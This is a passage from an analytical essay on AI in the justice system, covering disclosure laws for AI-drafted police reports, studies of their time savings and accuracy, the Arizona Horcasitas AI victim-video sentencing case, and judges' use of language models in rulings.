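California has the most detailed law. *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 1, 2026, requires police departments to adopt a policy under which any report that AI wrote in whole or in part names the program and states, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify the report. Departments must keep the first draft, which the law defines as the text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail.

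Utah requires departments to have a policy on generative AI, to disclose its use in reports and other records, and to have the author certify that they checked the record for accuracy. Police1's summary of the Utah law mentions no duty to keep drafts. Wyoming has neither requirement, although police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan are testing the software.

A saved first draft would let a defence lawyer see whether the officer changed anything. If forty-six of fifty reports by one officer were identical to their first drafts, that would be good evidence that the officer was not checking them. A lawyer could not collect this evidence in a state where departments may delete drafts. Even with the drafts, the lawyer would need the footage to find an invented detail that the officer overlooked, because the detail would appear in both versions.

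The California law does not fully solve Fenzel's problem either. Fenzel wanted the officer's original account, but the first draft records what the software wrote. An officer who lets the software write from audio may never have given an account. The law requires the draft to be kept, but a judge deciding on probable cause a day after the arrest may not see it.

Prosecutors and police chiefs have often set stricter rules than legislatures. The prosecutor in King County, Washington, told police in September 2024 that the office would not accept narratives written with AI assistance, and Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium in 2026. San Diego's police department told its officers in December 2025 that it had authorised no AI tools for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. These bans keep facts invented by AI out of reports, but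 they also stop officers from using software to correct their grammar.

### Whether the software helps

The best argument for these tools is that officers spend a lot of time writing reports and do not always write them well. An officer who writes six reports at the end of a shift may forget what a witness said or leave out a remark that helps the suspect. Software working from a transcript can include both. Techdirt reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has said Draft One could free up a quarter of an officer's time. Code Four, a competitor, advertises a 65 percent cut in report-writing time.

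The best test so far does not support claims of this size. In a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, published in October 2024, AI assistance did not significantly reduce the time officers spent on reports. Further analysis of more than 6,000 reports gave the same result. Language models have improved a lot since then, so newer products may save more time.

Careful checking also uses up much of the time that drafting saves. Suppose a report takes 40 minutes to write and the software cuts this to 14, the 65 percent reduction that Code Four advertises. If the officer then watches 45 minutes of footage to check the draft, the report takes 59 minutes in total. Even at double speed, the officer saves less than four minutes. An officer could choose to check only the important moments, but would then have to know which moments the software got wrong. Departments should be wary of claiming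 both large time savings and thorough review against the video.

In *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, published in May 2026, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested the quality of police reports drafted with AI. According to SmarterArticles, 92 supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience in approving reports, assessed 80 reports. Officers had drafted 20 of these with Draft One, but the supervisors did not know which. They rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, by a margin that would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. When asked which reports involved AI, they did no better than chance.

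Twenty reports is a small sample, and the ratings do not measure how many errors each report contained when checked against the footage. Still, supervisors seem able, on average, to notice that something is wrong with weaker reports, so their review has some value. But they cannot give AI-assisted reports extra attention unless those reports are labelled, so disclosure would help them as well as the defence.

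Officers may also check drafts less carefully over time. Police1 reports that Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police chiefs in October 2026 that an officer might examine the first few drafts closely but stop after dozens seemed accurate. This automation bias can harm officers themselves, because those who sign a report containing an invented fact may have trouble testifying credibly in later cases.

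### *State v. Horcasitas*

Disclosure would have been little help in *State v. Horcasitas*, because everyone in the courtroom already knew the video they were watching was made with AI. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which a likeness of her brother addressed the court. It first said that it had been created through AI from his picture and voice. It then spoke of forgiveness and told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could have been friends. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, Wales told Gault (2026) that she had written the words.

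The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called the video "genuine" and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas reflected the character he had heard about that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

The comparison with the prosecutors' request makes the sentence look harsher than it was. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Lang let him serve that term of more than two years at the same time, while prosecutors had wanted the terms to run one after the other. He will therefore spend less time in prison than they requested, as his lawyer pointed out in Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.

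The video surprised the defence lawyer, but he did not object. Wales had told her own lawyer about it only the night before, according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*. Because nobody objected, the Arizona Court of Appeals could reverse only for fundamental error, a much harder standard for a defendant to meet. On September 30, 2026, the court upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence for fundamental error.

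The judges accepted that a sentencing court may hear information a trial court would exclude, and that Arizona gives victims a right to speak. But ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* reports that, under the opinion, the information must still be minimally reliable and a victim's right does not override the defendant's right to due process. The judges did not object to the video's real footage of Pelkey, but found the synthetic part unreliable because it showed him expressing thoughts his sister had imagined. They wrote that this part "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed he would have said and his own voice.

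The court compared the video with photographs from an earlier Arizona case that showed a murdered police officer's children at his graveside. The photographs had come close to the limit of what is allowed, but they recorded a real event. The court held that the video went beyond that limit.

According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from any other video at a sentencing. The state added that Wales had been close to her brother and that the message was consistent with a statement he had written. These arguments would be a good defence of Wales reading the same words aloud, which she is prepared to do at the new hearing, but they defend the video less well because the judge did not treat the words as hers. He spoke of "his obvious forgiveness",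 meaning the brother's, although the video had stated that the likeness was AI.

"No disclaimer could cure that error," the court wrote. A disclaimer can explain how someone made a video, but it can't establish whether Pelkey would have forgiven his killer, because nobody could ask him. In Quidera's case, by contrast, more disclosure would have helped, because the trooper had been at the scene and could say what he saw. Lang had the agency and authority to disregard the video, but he had no way to test the claim that moved him.

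The court also took the video's effect on the judge more seriously than the Wisconsin court had taken the effect of the risk score in *Loomis*. It admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video influenced the sentence, but said "there is no question it played a role" and found the sentencing fundamentally unfair. It relied on what Lang had said from the bench, which makes the ruling harder to use against a judge who is moved by a video but says nothing. The video may have lengthened the sentence despite its message of forgiveness, possibly by making Pelkey seem more admirable and his death a greater loss.

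Prosecutors have appealed to the Arizona Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). If they lose, Horcasitas will go back before the same judge, who loved the video.

### Judges who use language models

Judges have begun to use the same kind of software for their own work. Courts in Pima County, Arizona, had been using AI for legal research for about a year by March 2025 (Pacelli, 2025, *Arizona Supreme Court adds AI reporters; Pima County Courts considering similar technology*).

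Colombia's Constitutional Court was one of the first high courts to consider what due process requires of a judge who uses AI in a ruling. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, ruled that a health insurer could not charge fees for an autistic child's therapies, and he included ChatGPT's answers in the ruling. He had asked it whether the law exempts autistic children from such fees, and also whether courts should grant claims of this kind.

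In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found that Padilla had not violated due process, because he had used ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his decision. It held that AI may assist a judge but may not replace the judge's own reasoning about facts, evidence and law. It also said that judges who use AI should disclose it, explain how they used it, and verify what it produces. The court ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidance, which it published that December.

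The order of events mattered a lot in this ruling, but outsiders usually have to rely on the judge's account of it. Padilla made his case easier to assess by publishing his questions. The one about granting the claim comes close to asking the software to decide, and readers can see that and object. They could not have done so if he had pasted in only the answers or used them without disclosing it.

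American judges have had more trouble with accuracy. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities lawsuit after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and misreported cases. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law at issue. In letters to the U.S. Senate that October, each judge said that a member of his staff had used a language model and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

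A trial judge in a Georgia divorce case signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. A state appeals court vacated the order in June 2025.

Invented cases are relatively easy to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look them up. If an AI draft cites real cases but ignores the defendant's best argument, the omission is much harder to notice, and nobody would withdraw the ruling for AI errors. The known withdrawals are therefore a poor measure of how often software has influenced a ruling.

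Court rules mostly leave the use of these tools to judges and require them to check the results. Interim guidance for the federal courts from July 2025 permits AI but warns against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases. California's courts must either ban generative AI or adopt a policy that requires staff to verify its output and protects confidential information. Arizona's Supreme Court has declined to ban judges from using AI and asked a committee to recommend standards that keep the public confident that AI "has not replaced human decision-making". The committee must report on its progress by March 1, 2027.

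### When drafting becomes deciding

Law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges, and some trial judges ask the winning side's lawyers to write the findings. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt a party's findings word for word, but it still treated such findings as the judge's own. The judge in that case had announced the result and the main reasons before asking for a draft, the losing side had a chance to respond to that draft, and the final version differed considerably from what the lawyers had submitted.

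The same three facts are a good guide to AI drafting. Suppose a judge decides to deny bail because the defendant has twice threatened a witness, notes this in two lines, and asks a language model to write it up. The software has helped with the wording. If she instead gives it the file and asks for a ruling, and it produces four pages denying bail, which she reads and signs, the result came from the software. She may agree with every sentence, but she has only failed to find a reason against the result. She has a duty to give her own reasons, and in the second case it is hard to tell which of the reasons are hers.

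Summaries can decide a case less visibly. If a judge asks for a two-page summary of a 400-page file and the software leaves out the hospital record that explains a missed court date, she will decide without it, however carefully she thinks. The stockyards ruling let assistants sift evidence, so relying on a summary is not improper in itself. But the lawyers should be able to see the summary, because they know the file and are most likely to notice what is missing.

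Drafting with a language model also removes a check that judges get from writing. A judge who sets out to justify a result sometimes finds that she can't, and changes her mind. A language model will write a plausible justification for whichever result she requests, so she may never discover the weakness in the one she chose. She can use the same ability to test her decision by asking for the strongest ruling the other way before she signs. If that version persuades her, she should be able to say which argument changed her mind.

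The Arizona Supreme Court uses AI for some public announcements in a way that avoids most of these problems. The justice who wrote an opinion also writes a summary of it, and one of two AI-generated reporters, called Victoria and Daniel, presents the summary. Anyone can check the presentation for mistakes by comparing it with the justice's own text.
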